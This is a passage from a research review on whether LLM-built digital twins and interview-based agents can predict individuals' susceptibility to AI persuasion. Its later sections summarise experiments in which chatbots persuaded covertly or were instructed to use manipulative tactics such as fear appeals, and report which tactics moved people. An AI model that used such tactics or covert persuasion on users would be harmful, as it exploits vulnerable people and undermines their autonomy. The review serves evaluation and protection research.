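It is harder to say whether the simulations lack the necessary information or fail to use it. Ahn and colleagues trained ridge regression, a conventional statistical model, to predict answers to each question from the same questionnaire records. It explained 9.00 per cent of the variation between people in Peng's studies, about twice as much as the language model, and 15.35 per cent on the repeated questions, about three times as much. The records therefore contain more information than the language model used, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the target question. The regression still fell well short of the 61.2 per cent that is stable, so much of what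 makes people different may be missing from the records.

The results also varied sharply by subject. On ten questions about people's own support for government policies, the person-by-item signal that the language model recovered accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variation between people, out of 55.7 available. On 29 questions outside that task, it accounted for 0.4 points out of 49.7. People were about equally distinctive on both sets, but the simulation reproduced almost none of that distinctiveness outside the policy questions.

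### Why susceptibility resembles the person-by-item signal

Nobody has applied this decomposition to measured changes in belief, but the arithmetic suggests that individual differences in susceptibility depend on the part that simulations recover least well. Treat Marian's rating of an annuity after a chatbot has promoted it, and her rating without any promotion, as answers to two different questions. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average human ratings in the two conditions, p Marian's person signal, and g₁ and g₀ her person-by-item signals. Leaving out noise, her susceptibility is

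Y(1) − Y(0) = (μ₁ + p + g₁) − (μ₀ + p + g₀) = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (g₁ − g₀)

Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels Marian's person signal, because a general tendency to give high or low ratings shifts both outcomes equally. This leaves the average effect of the chatbot and the difference between her two person-by-item signals, g₁ − g₀. Suppose the average person moves from 45 to 50, while Marian moves from 40 to 65. The average effect accounts for 5 of her 25 points, and g₁ − g₀ accounts for the other 20, which might reflect her fondness for a patient chatbot and her inexperience with money.

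There are two reasons to be careful with this inference. First, some people may be more easily swayed by almost any attempt at influence. An analysis of their ordinary answers cannot detect such a general tendency, but simulations might reproduce it better than they reproduce reactions to a single attempt. Second, the share of 54.8 points describes people's answers rather than changes in them, so it doesn't measure how much people differ in susceptibility.

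Measured changes are also noisier than single answers, which makes a simulation of susceptibility harder to check. Suppose g₁ and g₀ each have a variance of 54.8, as in the panel data. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.8, since a person's views on an annuity should be similar in both conditions. The variance of their difference is 2 × 54.8 × (1 − 0.8), or about 22. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, the difference has twice the noise variance of a single rating, or about 78. Only 22 per cent of the variation in measured changes would be stable, compared with 61 per cent for a single answer. Even a simulation that predicted every person's true susceptibility would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the measured changes.

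### Agents that resemble their own person

Park and colleagues obtained much better results on the General Social Survey. Their agents given both interviews and survey answers matched the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time, and matched a generic simulation with no personal information 64 per cent of the time.

With interviews alone, the agents resembled their own person more than the generic simulation, but by only 4 percentage points. When agents with both kinds of information departed from the generic answer, they matched the person 67 per cent of the time. The generic answer was right in at most a quarter of those cases, so most of the departures corrected an error.

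When agents depart from the generic answer, they often give a group stereotype instead, so Park and colleagues also compared the agents with demographic personas of the same people. Agents with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the persona 69 per cent. Agents with interviews alone leaned slightly towards the stereotype, agreeing with the person 69 per cent of the time and with the persona 72 per cent. But on questions where the participant had given the same answer twice, they agreed with the person more often than with the persona, by 1.5 points.

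Simulated answers can resemble the stereotype more than the person, even when a persona includes more than the usual demographics. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, two language models answered 15 attitude questions as 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, using profiles that included personal values. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched person, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with that profile. Real respondents' answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.44. The profile explained 19 per cent of the variation in human answers, and it produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as it explained in the human ones.

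Unlike the simulations in Ahn's four datasets, Park and colleagues' agents were more accurate than a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. In Park's study, that baseline would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. Demographic personas barely improved on it, at 60.4 per cent, but interview-based agents reached 69.4 per cent and agents with both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8 per cent. When retested, people repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Interviews therefore closed about half of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers closed about two-thirds.

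These results are strong, but the generic and stereotype comparisons were not part of the original preregistration. Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. The team collected its data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards. Outside researchers cannot repeat the interview simulations because the transcripts are not public.

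### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate correlations. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for personality in interview-based agents, much higher than Peng's 0.197, but they calculated it within each person, across five personality traits. A simulation can do well on this measure by giving everyone higher ratings on the traits where most people rate themselves higher. The correlation falls to 0.56 when calculated across people, one trait at a time. Zhang and Ma also found that correlations within a person's profile were consistently higher than correlations across people on a single question.

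The table below compares results across people only. The last column shows what each correlation would mean for picking the top 50 of 1,000 people by their simulated scores. It gives the number who would also be in the top 50 by their real scores, assuming that real and simulated scores follow a joint normal distribution. Picking 50 people at random would find two or three.

| Simulation and outcome | Correlation across people | People's own retest correlation | True top 50 among the 50 picked |
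|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire twins, 19 new studies | 0.20 | Not measured | 5 |
| Interview-based agents, survey questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Interview-based agents, personality traits | 0.56 | 0.86 | 14 |
| Interview-based agents, economic games | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4 |

The survey figure estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation between answers on a short scale. The personality figure is almost the same without that adjustment, so the choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. Interview-based agents distinguish people much better on attitudes and personality than Peng's twins did in new studies, but worse in economic games.

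A twin can also fail the comparison with a generic simulation even if it predicts as well as its information allows. Suppose the generic answer equals the human average, and a twin makes the best possible prediction from information that explains a share s of the variation between people. In units of the human standard deviation, the twin's typical (root-mean-square) distance is √s from the generic answer and √(1 − s) from the person, so it is closer to the person only if s is more than one half. In Ahn's repeated questions, noise limits s to about 0.61 even for a perfect predictor. Peng's twins could therefore fail this test even if they used their information well, although their low correlations show that they captured little about individuals. Real generic answers often differ from the human average, which makes the test easier to pass.

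Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, while Peng's main results came from GPT-4.1, but the newer model explains less of the difference between their results than one might expect. In Park's study, Opus 5.5 was more accurate than the older GPT-4o, but adding interviews improved both by about the same amount. Accuracy rose by 9.0 percentage points with Opus 5.5, from 60.4 to 69.4 per cent, and by 9.4 points with GPT-4o, from 56.2 to 65.6 per cent.

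Peng's studies lead to the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation with any set-up was 0.232, using GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Nobody has published a test of Opus 5.5 on those studies. The data are public, so researchers could run one without recruiting anyone.

As with the spread of answers, interviews had no special advantage over questionnaires. Park's agents built from survey answers alone were right 69.3 per cent of the time, practically the same as those built from interviews. How closely the personal material relates to the questions matters more.

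The General Social Survey overlaps a good deal with the information given to Park's agents. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, and they never gave an agent the answer it had to predict. Even so, when they had Opus 5.5 search 200 interview transcripts, it found that participants had stated their answers to 10.5 per cent of the remaining survey questions. Including answers that it could infer with reasonable confidence raised the figure to 41.4 per cent. For instance, one participant's remark that she didn't trust banks "with the way banks have been going lately" almost answers a question about confidence in banks. For agents built from survey answers, the other answers stated or implied the one to be predicted in 54.8 per cent of cases.

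Overlap doesn't account for the whole advantage of interviews. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, interview-based agents were still about five percentage points more accurate than demographic personas. But overlap would explain why Ahn's team found much more individual signal on policy questions than elsewhere. It also fits Zhang and Ma's finding that, when they simulated personality, the few earlier answers most relevant to it worked nearly as well as everything they knew about the person.

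The questionnaires probably contained little that was relevant to the new studies. The strongest evidence is the performance of a conventional machine-learning model that Peng and colleagues trained on the same 500 answers. For each outcome it predicted, the model could also learn from up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question. Even with this extra data, its correlation across people stayed below 0.29. A similar model in Park's study reached 72.6 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey, so the survey answers there were much more informative.

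Familiarity may help too. The General Social Survey has run for decades, and a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about which attitudes go together. Peng and colleagues found signs that models draw on such material. Their twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one. But familiarity is not enough by itself, because the demographic personas answered the same General Social Survey questions and did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Interview-based agents also barely predicted which participants would be more generous in the economic games, which are among the best-known experiments in social science.

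A model also gains less from training when it is tested on new questions. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. It predicted other participants' responses with 75.2 per cent accuracy, better than any of their untrained simulations. Peng's team tested their trained model on new questions as well as new people, and training made it worse at representing individuals. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast in a third model, trained on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.57 per cent of the variation between people in those studies but only 0.73 per cent in 40 others.

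The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Simulations can track individuals fairly well when the personal material bears on the question, and poorly when it doesn't. Overlap in subject is the best-supported explanation for the difference, but no study has yet tested this directly by giving the same people both a long interview and a set of unfamiliar tasks like Peng's.

A conversation with a manipulative chatbot resembles an unfamiliar task more than a standard survey question. Marian at least talks about money, strangers and chatbots in her interview, whereas a questionnaire would cover these only if its designers had thought to ask about them.

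## What interviews reveal about decisions and reactions to new material

Interview-based agents answer attitude questions fairly well, but attitudes don't always determine what someone will do. A person who values both honesty and family harmony might tell a relative an unwelcome truth or keep quiet. Evaluators who test a chatbot on simulated users need to predict decisions like this, often in response to something the interview didn't cover.

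### Dilemmas, advertisements and games

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI interview 46 adults and tried to predict how they would resolve 25 dilemmas. The AI asked each person ten open questions on subjects such as fears, stress and conflicting values, then three to five follow-up questions about unclear or emotional answers. Participants typed their replies over about an hour. The dilemmas were everyday versions of well-known psychological tests. One involved a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and another involved a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

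OpenAI's GPT-5 then answered the dilemmas on each person's behalf, using different parts of the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5, answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| GPT-5, full transcript | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, the interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

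Accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher with the full transcript than with no information (95 per cent confidence interval −2.4 to +4.1). Interviews are therefore unlikely to help as much on these dilemmas as on the General Social Survey, where they added nine points, but a gain of three or four points remains possible. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was right 35.7 per cent of the time with the full transcript and 37.2 per cent with no information.

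Interviews may help slightly more with reactions to advertising. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied homeowners who might buy new windows or doors. An AI interviewer that adapted its questions spoke with 139 of them, and another 154 homeowners recorded spoken answers to fixed questions. The sessions lasted about half an hour. Participants also rated two pieces of direct mail and two commercials, ranked two sets of three marketing claims, and explained their reactions. None of this material had come up in the interviews.

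The researchers built digital twins of the same people with one of Google's lighter Gemini models. Some twins had only demographics and screening answers, such as the value of the person's home. Others also had the interview and the person's scores on four consumer traits, including price consciousness.

| Participants and twins | Accuracy of ratings | Agreement in rankings | Similarity of explanations |
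|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, demographic twins | 0.726 | 0.260 | 0.734 |
| Fixed questions, full twins | 0.742 | 0.344 | 0.758 |
| Adaptive questions, demographic twins | 0.731 | 0.314 | 0.723 |
| Adaptive questions, full twins | 0.743 | 0.345 | 0.744 |

Rating accuracy is calculated as in Peng's studies, here on a five-point scale. Agreement in rankings is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The last column gives a numerical measure of how similar the two explanations are in meaning.

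The full twins did better than the demographic twins on all three measures in the fixed group, but in the adaptive group only the improvement in explanations was statistically significant. The gains were small. In the fixed group, the average rating error fell from 1.10 to 1.03 points, and the share of pairs of claims ranked in the right order rose from 63 to 67 per cent. Since the full twins also had trait scores, the interview may not account for all of the improvement.

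Deng and colleagues also tested whether the twins ranked participants correctly on each rating question. They had to exclude 8 of the 20 questions because everyone had the same rating in at least one sample or resample. Each group had more than 130 people, so the uniform ratings almost certainly came from the twins.

Interviews did not help when Park and colleagues simulated five economic games played for real money. In the dictator game, a player divides $5 with a stranger. In the trust game, one player can send up to $3 to another, who receives triple the amount sent and decides how much to return. The other games test whether people cooperate when they could earn more by letting others bear the cost.

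On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible choices, the average error was 0.27 for demographic personas, 0.28 for interview-based agents and 0.29 for agents with both interviews and survey answers. The differences were not statistically significant. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own first choices by 0.21. In the dictator game, interview-based agents were still typically off by a little under one dollar out of five.

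Agents with interviews and survey answers predicted the pattern of each participant's choices across the five games less accurately than demographic personas did. The correlation between a participant's choices and the agent's was 0.45 for agents with interviews and survey answers and 0.56 for demographic personas.

### What the transcripts leave out

Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the transcripts in two ways to find out whether the interviews lacked the relevant information or GPT-5 failed to use it.

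The first audit covered 453 wrong predictions by GPT-5 on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. The auditor knew both the participant's answer and GPT-5's, and looked for an interview passage that would make one option seem more likely than another to a careful reader. It found none for 85.0 per cent of the errors. GPT-5 had overlooked a useful passage in 3.8 per cent of cases, failed to combine several passages in 4.4 per cent, and drawn the wrong conclusion from a suitable passage in 6.8 per cent.

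In 60 per cent of the errors without distinguishing evidence, the transcript contained related information that didn't settle the question. Marian's interview, for example, shows that she hides the size of her loss from her son. That makes her less likely to ask him about an annuity, but we can't tell whether she would ask a friend, consult the chatbot again or decide alone.

In the first audit, Opus 5.5 knew the right answers. It found distinguishing evidence for 63 per cent of a sample of 60 correct predictions, compared with 15 per cent of the errors. Knowing the answers may have made it too easy to find evidence for them, so in the second audit Opus 5.5 saw neither the answers nor the predictions. It judged all 782 combinations of participant and dilemma and found relevant evidence in 52 per cent of them. Only nine included an explicit statement about the kind of situation in the dilemma.

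Following this evidence would have made predictions worse. When the auditor found evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice in 35 per cent of cases, while predicting the most common answer would have been right in 48.3 per cent of the same cases. GPT-5 was about as accurate in those cases (43.1 per cent) as in the rest (41.0 per cent).

A second model repeated both audits and reached similar conclusions, but no human checked the judgements. If language models are generally poor at inferring someone's decisions from a story, the auditing models would have the same weakness as GPT-5, and a perceptive human reader might have found evidence that they all missed.

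Many participants may also have had no stable rule for an interview to uncover. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same position in both only 33 per cent of the time, close to what random choices among three or four positions would produce. GPT-5 was more consistent, at 48 per cent with the full transcript and 60 per cent with no personal information. Because participants never answered the identical dilemma twice, nobody knows how accurate a perfect simulation of them could have been.

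Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than the rules they use to make decisions. They asked GPT-5 to make two guesses at each participant's type in Myers-Briggs, a popular 16-type personality classification. Adding the adaptive follow-up questions to the ten core answers raised the share of participants for whom either guess was correct from 32.6 to 54.3 per cent, but raised accuracy on the dilemmas by only half a percentage point.

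The evidence for this contrast is weak. The same follow-ups raised accuracy at classifying people as high or low on each Big Five trait only from 60.4 to 61.7 per cent, and psychologists use the Big Five more widely than Myers-Briggs. Participants also reported their own Myers-Briggs types, and could give two if they were unsure.

The sample also limits the conclusions, because 36 of the 46 participants were in their twenties. An hour of typing probably produces less material than the two hours of speech in Park and colleagues' study. The dilemmas had no correct answers and no consequences, unlike a decision about whether to send money to a stranger. Still, the economic games did have consequences, and the interviews contained even less about them. Opus 5.5 searched 200 of Park and colleagues' transcripts and found none that stated how the person would play. It found a basis for inferring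 the choice in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with 41.4 per cent for the survey questions.

Deng and colleagues found a similar link between relevant information and accuracy. A language model rated, from 0 to 4, how much participants' explanations of their reactions drew on what they had said in the interview. The twin's rating error was about 0.12 points lower for each additional point on this scale. Because the explanations were the participants' own, this analysis shows more directly than the audits what information they thought had mattered to them.

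### Decisions that are too deliberate

The other source of error Deng and colleagues identify is a difference in reasoning between the twin and the person. The same language model rated how closely each twin's explanation matched the person's. Each additional point on this scale was associated with a rating error about 0.34 points smaller, nearly three times the reduction for relevant information. But the comparison partly measures the same agreement twice, because a twin that happens to like an advertisement will tend to give the same reasons as a person who likes it.

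The twins also sounded more analytical than the participants. On a scale from 0 (intuitive) to 4 (deliberate), explanations of the direct mail averaged 1.31 for participants and 2.18 for their twins, and explanations of the commercials averaged 1.60 and 2.23. Participants tended to respond to what they saw or heard, while the twins drew more on facts from the interview.

In the economic games, the agents came closer than people to the choice that would earn them the most money, a distortion known as hyper-rationality. In the trust game, a second player who cares only about money returns nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing. Many people send money anyway. Park and colleagues' measure of hyper-rationality was 0.042 for demographic personas, 0.043 for agents with interviews and survey answers, and 0.013 for the participants. Hyper-rationality was the only one of their eight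 measures of distortion that did not improve when agents had richer information.

Training an open-weight model on other participants' choices didn't solve the problem. The average error fell to 0.24, but the model's answers became too generous and were the same for nearly everyone.

GPT-5 had a different bias on the dilemmas. In the 31 cases where it drew the wrong conclusion from suitable evidence, it tended to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation. In a dilemma about a friend who kept cancelling plans, it chose to talk things through, while participants chose to withdraw or set a limit. These cases are too few to show how common the bias is.

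If these habits carry over to conversations with a manipulative chatbot, simulated users may miss some of the ways it could harm people. The first player in the trust game, like a victim of fraud, hands money to a stranger hoping to get more back. Agents that are too cautious in the game may also be too cautious with a fraudster. An agent built from Marian's interview might remember the man from the bank and reject the annuity on principle, while Marian herself might respond to the chatbot's patience and not think of him until later.

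### Adaptive and fixed questions

Neither study found that letting the interviewer follow up on interesting answers improved predictions, even though such an interviewer ought to learn more about a person than one that asks a fixed list of questions.

Su and colleagues asked the same 26 participants both adaptive follow-ups and four fixed questions, such as one about a time they had broken a principle they usually followed. Accuracy on the dilemmas was 40.2 per cent with the adaptive questions and 39.4 per cent with the fixed ones, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.8 to +4.2 points. GPT-5 did use the fixed answers, citing them in 59 per cent of its predictions, compared with 38 per cent for the adaptive ones. The comparison wasn't fully balanced, because the fixed answers were somewhat shorter and participants gave them after seeing the dilemmas.

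Deng and colleagues randomly assigned people to an adaptive interview or one with fixed questions. Participants said more in the adaptive interviews, averaging 952 words against 609, and covered more topics. Yet the full twins in the two groups were about equally accurate at predicting ratings and rankings. Fixed questions produced significant gains over demographics on more measures, but the gains did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study doesn't show that either type of interview is better.

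Both types of interview in Deng and colleagues' study covered the same subjects, and the fixed questions asked for considerable detail. The researchers suggest that the choice of subjects matters more than how much the interviewer adapts the questions to the person's answers.

Adaptive interviews were better for discovering things the researchers had not anticipated. The 139 adaptive interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the 154 fixed ones. In research on susceptibility, adaptive interviews with people misled by a chatbot or fraudster could help identify which circumstances matter. Researchers could then ask everyone fixed questions about those circumstances, which would make the answers easier to compare.

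### An interview about susceptibility

Park and colleagues' script already covers some circumstances that could make a person vulnerable, including debts, depression, social support and whether the person could pay for a $400 emergency. It has no questions about scams, chatbots or attempts at persuasion. Marian mentions the fraud only because a question about emotional struggles reminds her of it, and another victim might answer the same question by talking about a divorce.

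When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview transcript, the agents' accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, preserving about three-quarters of their advantage over demographic personas. A random fifth of a long interview still touches on many subjects, so a short interview might not do quite as well. But the result suggests that researchers could cut much of the life story from the script without losing most of the interview's value.

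Su and colleagues recommend questions about concrete situations that resemble the decisions to be predicted, and about what people did in the past instead of what they think they should do. For susceptibility to AI influence, an interviewer might ask:

| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Past scams | Tell me about the last time a stranger tried to get money or personal details from you. What did you do in the first few minutes? |
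| Reliance on chatbots | When did you last follow a chatbot's advice about something important? Did you check it with anyone first? |
| Response to pressure | Describe a time when someone wanted you to decide on the spot. What happened when you hesitated? |
| People to consult | If you got a tempting offer tonight, whom would you talk to before you replied? |

None of the three studies tested these questions, and they may not be enough. Su and colleagues' fixed questions also asked for concrete examples, including compromises and disagreements, but did not improve accuracy. People may also be too ashamed to describe a scam, or may not know that someone manipulated them, so those at greatest risk could give some of the least informative answers.

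Observing people's behaviour might predict their reactions better than asking about it. Deng and colleagues also gave the twins in the adaptive group the person's response to a similar item. For example, a twin predicting someone's reaction to one commercial could see that person's ratings and explanation of the other. Rating accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, nearly four times the gain from adding the interview and trait scores to demographics. The improvement in rankings, from 0.348 to 0.370, was not statistically significant.

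This result does not transfer directly to susceptibility. The researchers suggest that the extra response may reflect how positively a person rates advertisements in general, and that tendency cancels out of susceptibility, as Marian's person signal did.

An earlier change of mind would be a more useful sample of behaviour. Participants could rate their interest in a film, talk with a chatbot that recommends it, and then rate their interest again. A randomly chosen comparison group could discuss something else, to show how much ratings change without a recommendation.

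One such test would reveal little about an individual. In the earlier illustration, only 22 per cent of the variation in measured changes was stable. If k tests all measured the same underlying tendency with independent noise, the stable share of their average would be

22k / (22k + 78)

Six tests would raise it to 63 per cent, about the same as for a single ordinary survey answer. But more tests about films would not help if people who are easily persuaded to watch one are no more likely than others to buy an annuity. The tests would have to resemble the harmful situation without causing harm, which may be difficult.

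Park and colleagues suggest supplementing interviews with records of observed behaviour, such as computer use. A person's past conversations with chatbots might be especially relevant, but a large record is not necessarily informative. Su or one of her co-authors took part in their study and also asked an AI assistant with months of memory about them to predict their answers. The assistant was right 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for GPT-5 with the interview transcript. This is a single case, and the assistant had already seen some of the study materials.

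To test an interview about susceptibility, researchers could give the same people that interview and a life-story interview, build an agent from each interview, and then run a randomised experiment with a mild attempt at influence. If the questions about susceptibility help, the agents built from them should better identify the people the attempt affects most.

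## Human studies of who is moved by AI

To judge whether a simulation reproduces susceptibility, researchers need to know how AI influences real people. Experiments have measured the average effect of a persuasive conversation fairly precisely. They provide much less evidence on how widely the effect varies from person to person, and their results conflict on who is most affected.

### Average effects in experiments and in ordinary use

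*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the treatment group the model argued for one side, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The groups' final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points across conditions, and the difference reached 11.8 points for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

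AI systems can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants who talked with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across conditions, and the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A simulation that correctly predicts changes in opinion may therefore be wrong about who signs a petition or pays money.

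Effects are much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 US voters to use a chatbot that the researchers had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

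One reason for the gap is that four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Being assigned to that group raised the share of people who saw the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on people who saw the argument, assuming the instruction affected nobody else. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark also seems to persuade less than a sustained argument.

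A person's risk from a chatbot thus depends on both how often it has a chance to influence them and how they respond. A test in which a simulated user discusses an annuity for ten turns measures only the response. Marian, the retired bookkeeper, might be easy to persuade about annuities but never bring them up.

### Why an experiment cannot show which people moved

A person whose rating moves from 40 to 60 after talking to a chatbot may have been reconsidering already, or may use the scale inconsistently. No experiment can show how that person would have answered without the conversation.

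Even the spread of individual effects is uncertain. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of people's final ratings with and without the attempt at influence, and let ρ be the correlation between the two ratings that the same person would give. The variance of the individual effects is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

An experiment can estimate the standard deviations of ratings with and without the chatbot (σ₁ and σ₀), but not the correlation between each person's two ratings (ρ), because nobody gives both. Suppose a chatbot raises the average rating by 10 points and both standard deviations are 25. If ρ is 1, everyone moves by exactly 10 points. If ρ is 0.9, the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With normally distributed ratings, about 19 per cent of people would then move more than 20 points, and another 19 per cent would move away from the chatbot's position. The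 ratings in the chatbot and control groups would look the same in either case. Ratings taken before the conversation can narrow the range of possible values for ρ, but can't determine it.

Researchers therefore estimate individual susceptibility indirectly, most often by comparing the average effect in different subgroups. Such comparisons need very large samples, because the difference between the effects in two subgroups of the same size and variability has twice the standard error of the overall effect. In Velez and colleagues' study the overall standard error was 0.018, so the difference between two halves of the sample would have a standard error of about 0.036. To be statistically significant, that difference would have to be about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the average effect.

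Another approach is to expose the same people repeatedly, with some sessions free of persuasion for comparison, but earlier sessions can change how people respond to later ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, some participants learned after each conversation whether the advice had been right. Among them, an AI adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 21 per cent on the fifth question, compared with 67 per cent for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 per cent respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. A series of tests with feedback may therefore leave people less susceptible than they were at the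 start.

Researchers can also test predictions of who will be affected. Velez and colleagues tested a related prediction, of who would be exposed to more persuasion. They replayed participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instruction added, to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted mentions went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. However, the average effect was too small for differences to show up easily.

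### Differences between groups

The table below gives the clearest comparisons from these experiments.

| Characteristic | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreement with the AI's position | Average effect of 15.2 points among people who disagreed, 9.4 among everyone | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Trust in the chatbot beforehand | 0.060 standard deviations with trust, 0.021 without; difference not significant | Velez and colleagues |
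| Confidence in a correct answer | AI persuades 82% of people who are 50% confident, 60% of those who are 90% confident | Jones and colleagues |
| Score on a susceptibility questionnaire | Persuasion rate 3.9 percentage points higher per standard deviation | Jones and colleagues |
| Self-rated expertise in the subject | No protection found | Jones and colleagues |

The largest differences come from a person's starting position on the topic rather than their general character. People who disagree with a chatbot have more room on the scale to move towards it, so a larger shift doesn't necessarily mean they are easier to persuade. Confidence also varies by question, so someone who is sure about gravity but unsure about probability may be hard to influence on the first and easy to influence on the second. A simulated user's shift therefore means little unless the simulated user starts with the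 right opinion and the right level of confidence.

Confidence protected people from persuasion mainly when their first answer was right. Among participants whose first answer was wrong, the predicted persuasion rate was 83 per cent at 50 per cent confidence and 77 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, a decline that was not statistically significant. A simulation that treats all confident people as equally hard to persuade would not reproduce this difference.

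The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire, comes closest to measuring a general tendency to be persuaded, but it predicted little. If an AI persuades 70 per cent of people on average, it would persuade about 74 per cent of those one standard deviation above the mean score and 66 per cent of those one below. The score would explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in who changed their answer. The participants were undergraduates, and they completed the scale after the conversations, so being persuaded may have affected how they described themselves.

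The ranking of groups can reverse when the method of persuasion changes, so a ranking based on one method may not hold for another. In the stealth condition, Velez and colleagues found a larger effect on opponents of basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than on supporters (0.022), but the open conversation moved supporters more (0.42, against 0.22 for opponents). The reversal may have occurred because the stealth chatbot raised the policy more often when arguing for it than when arguing against it. The researchers had not planned this comparison of supporters and opponents.

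### Differences between countries and subjects

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments in which participants faced choices that appeared to have consequences. Participants gave an opinion about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either had at least five exchanges with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The model had two versions with the same hidden goal, but only one was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear.

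Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to consult an adviser, or giving up part of their payment to donate, invest or try the supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The model had the strongest effects in finance. With or without manipulative tactics, it was better than the cards at reversing people's initial preferences and at getting them to stake their bonus on the investment. On public policy, both versions were also better at changing beliefs and gaining signatures. In health, the version with manipulative tactics reversed more preferences than the cards did, but the version without them was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

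These results can't be attributed entirely to the subject matter. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews from other people. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. A weak result for the model relative to the cards therefore doesn't mean people are hard to influence about their health.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not, but the two versions were about equally effective. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, since the researchers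 did not assign individual tactics at random. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These tests compared how often each outcome occurred with the conditions combined, rather than how much the model increased it relative to the cards, so they can't show whether susceptibility differs by country. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions or try supplements in general, outcomes would differ between countries even if the model had no effect.

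The same caution applies to simulations. If an Indian persona agrees to donate more often than a British one, the simulation may match the human data without reproducing any difference in susceptibility. Evaluators would also need to simulate the control condition and compare how much the AI changes how often each persona agrees to donate.

### Self-reported influence in Talk2AI

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for the traits of people who are open to influence. In their study, Talk2AI, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model, 3,080 in all. Each person discussed one subject (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model throughout. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views, how strongly they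 still held their original arguments, and how human the model seemed.

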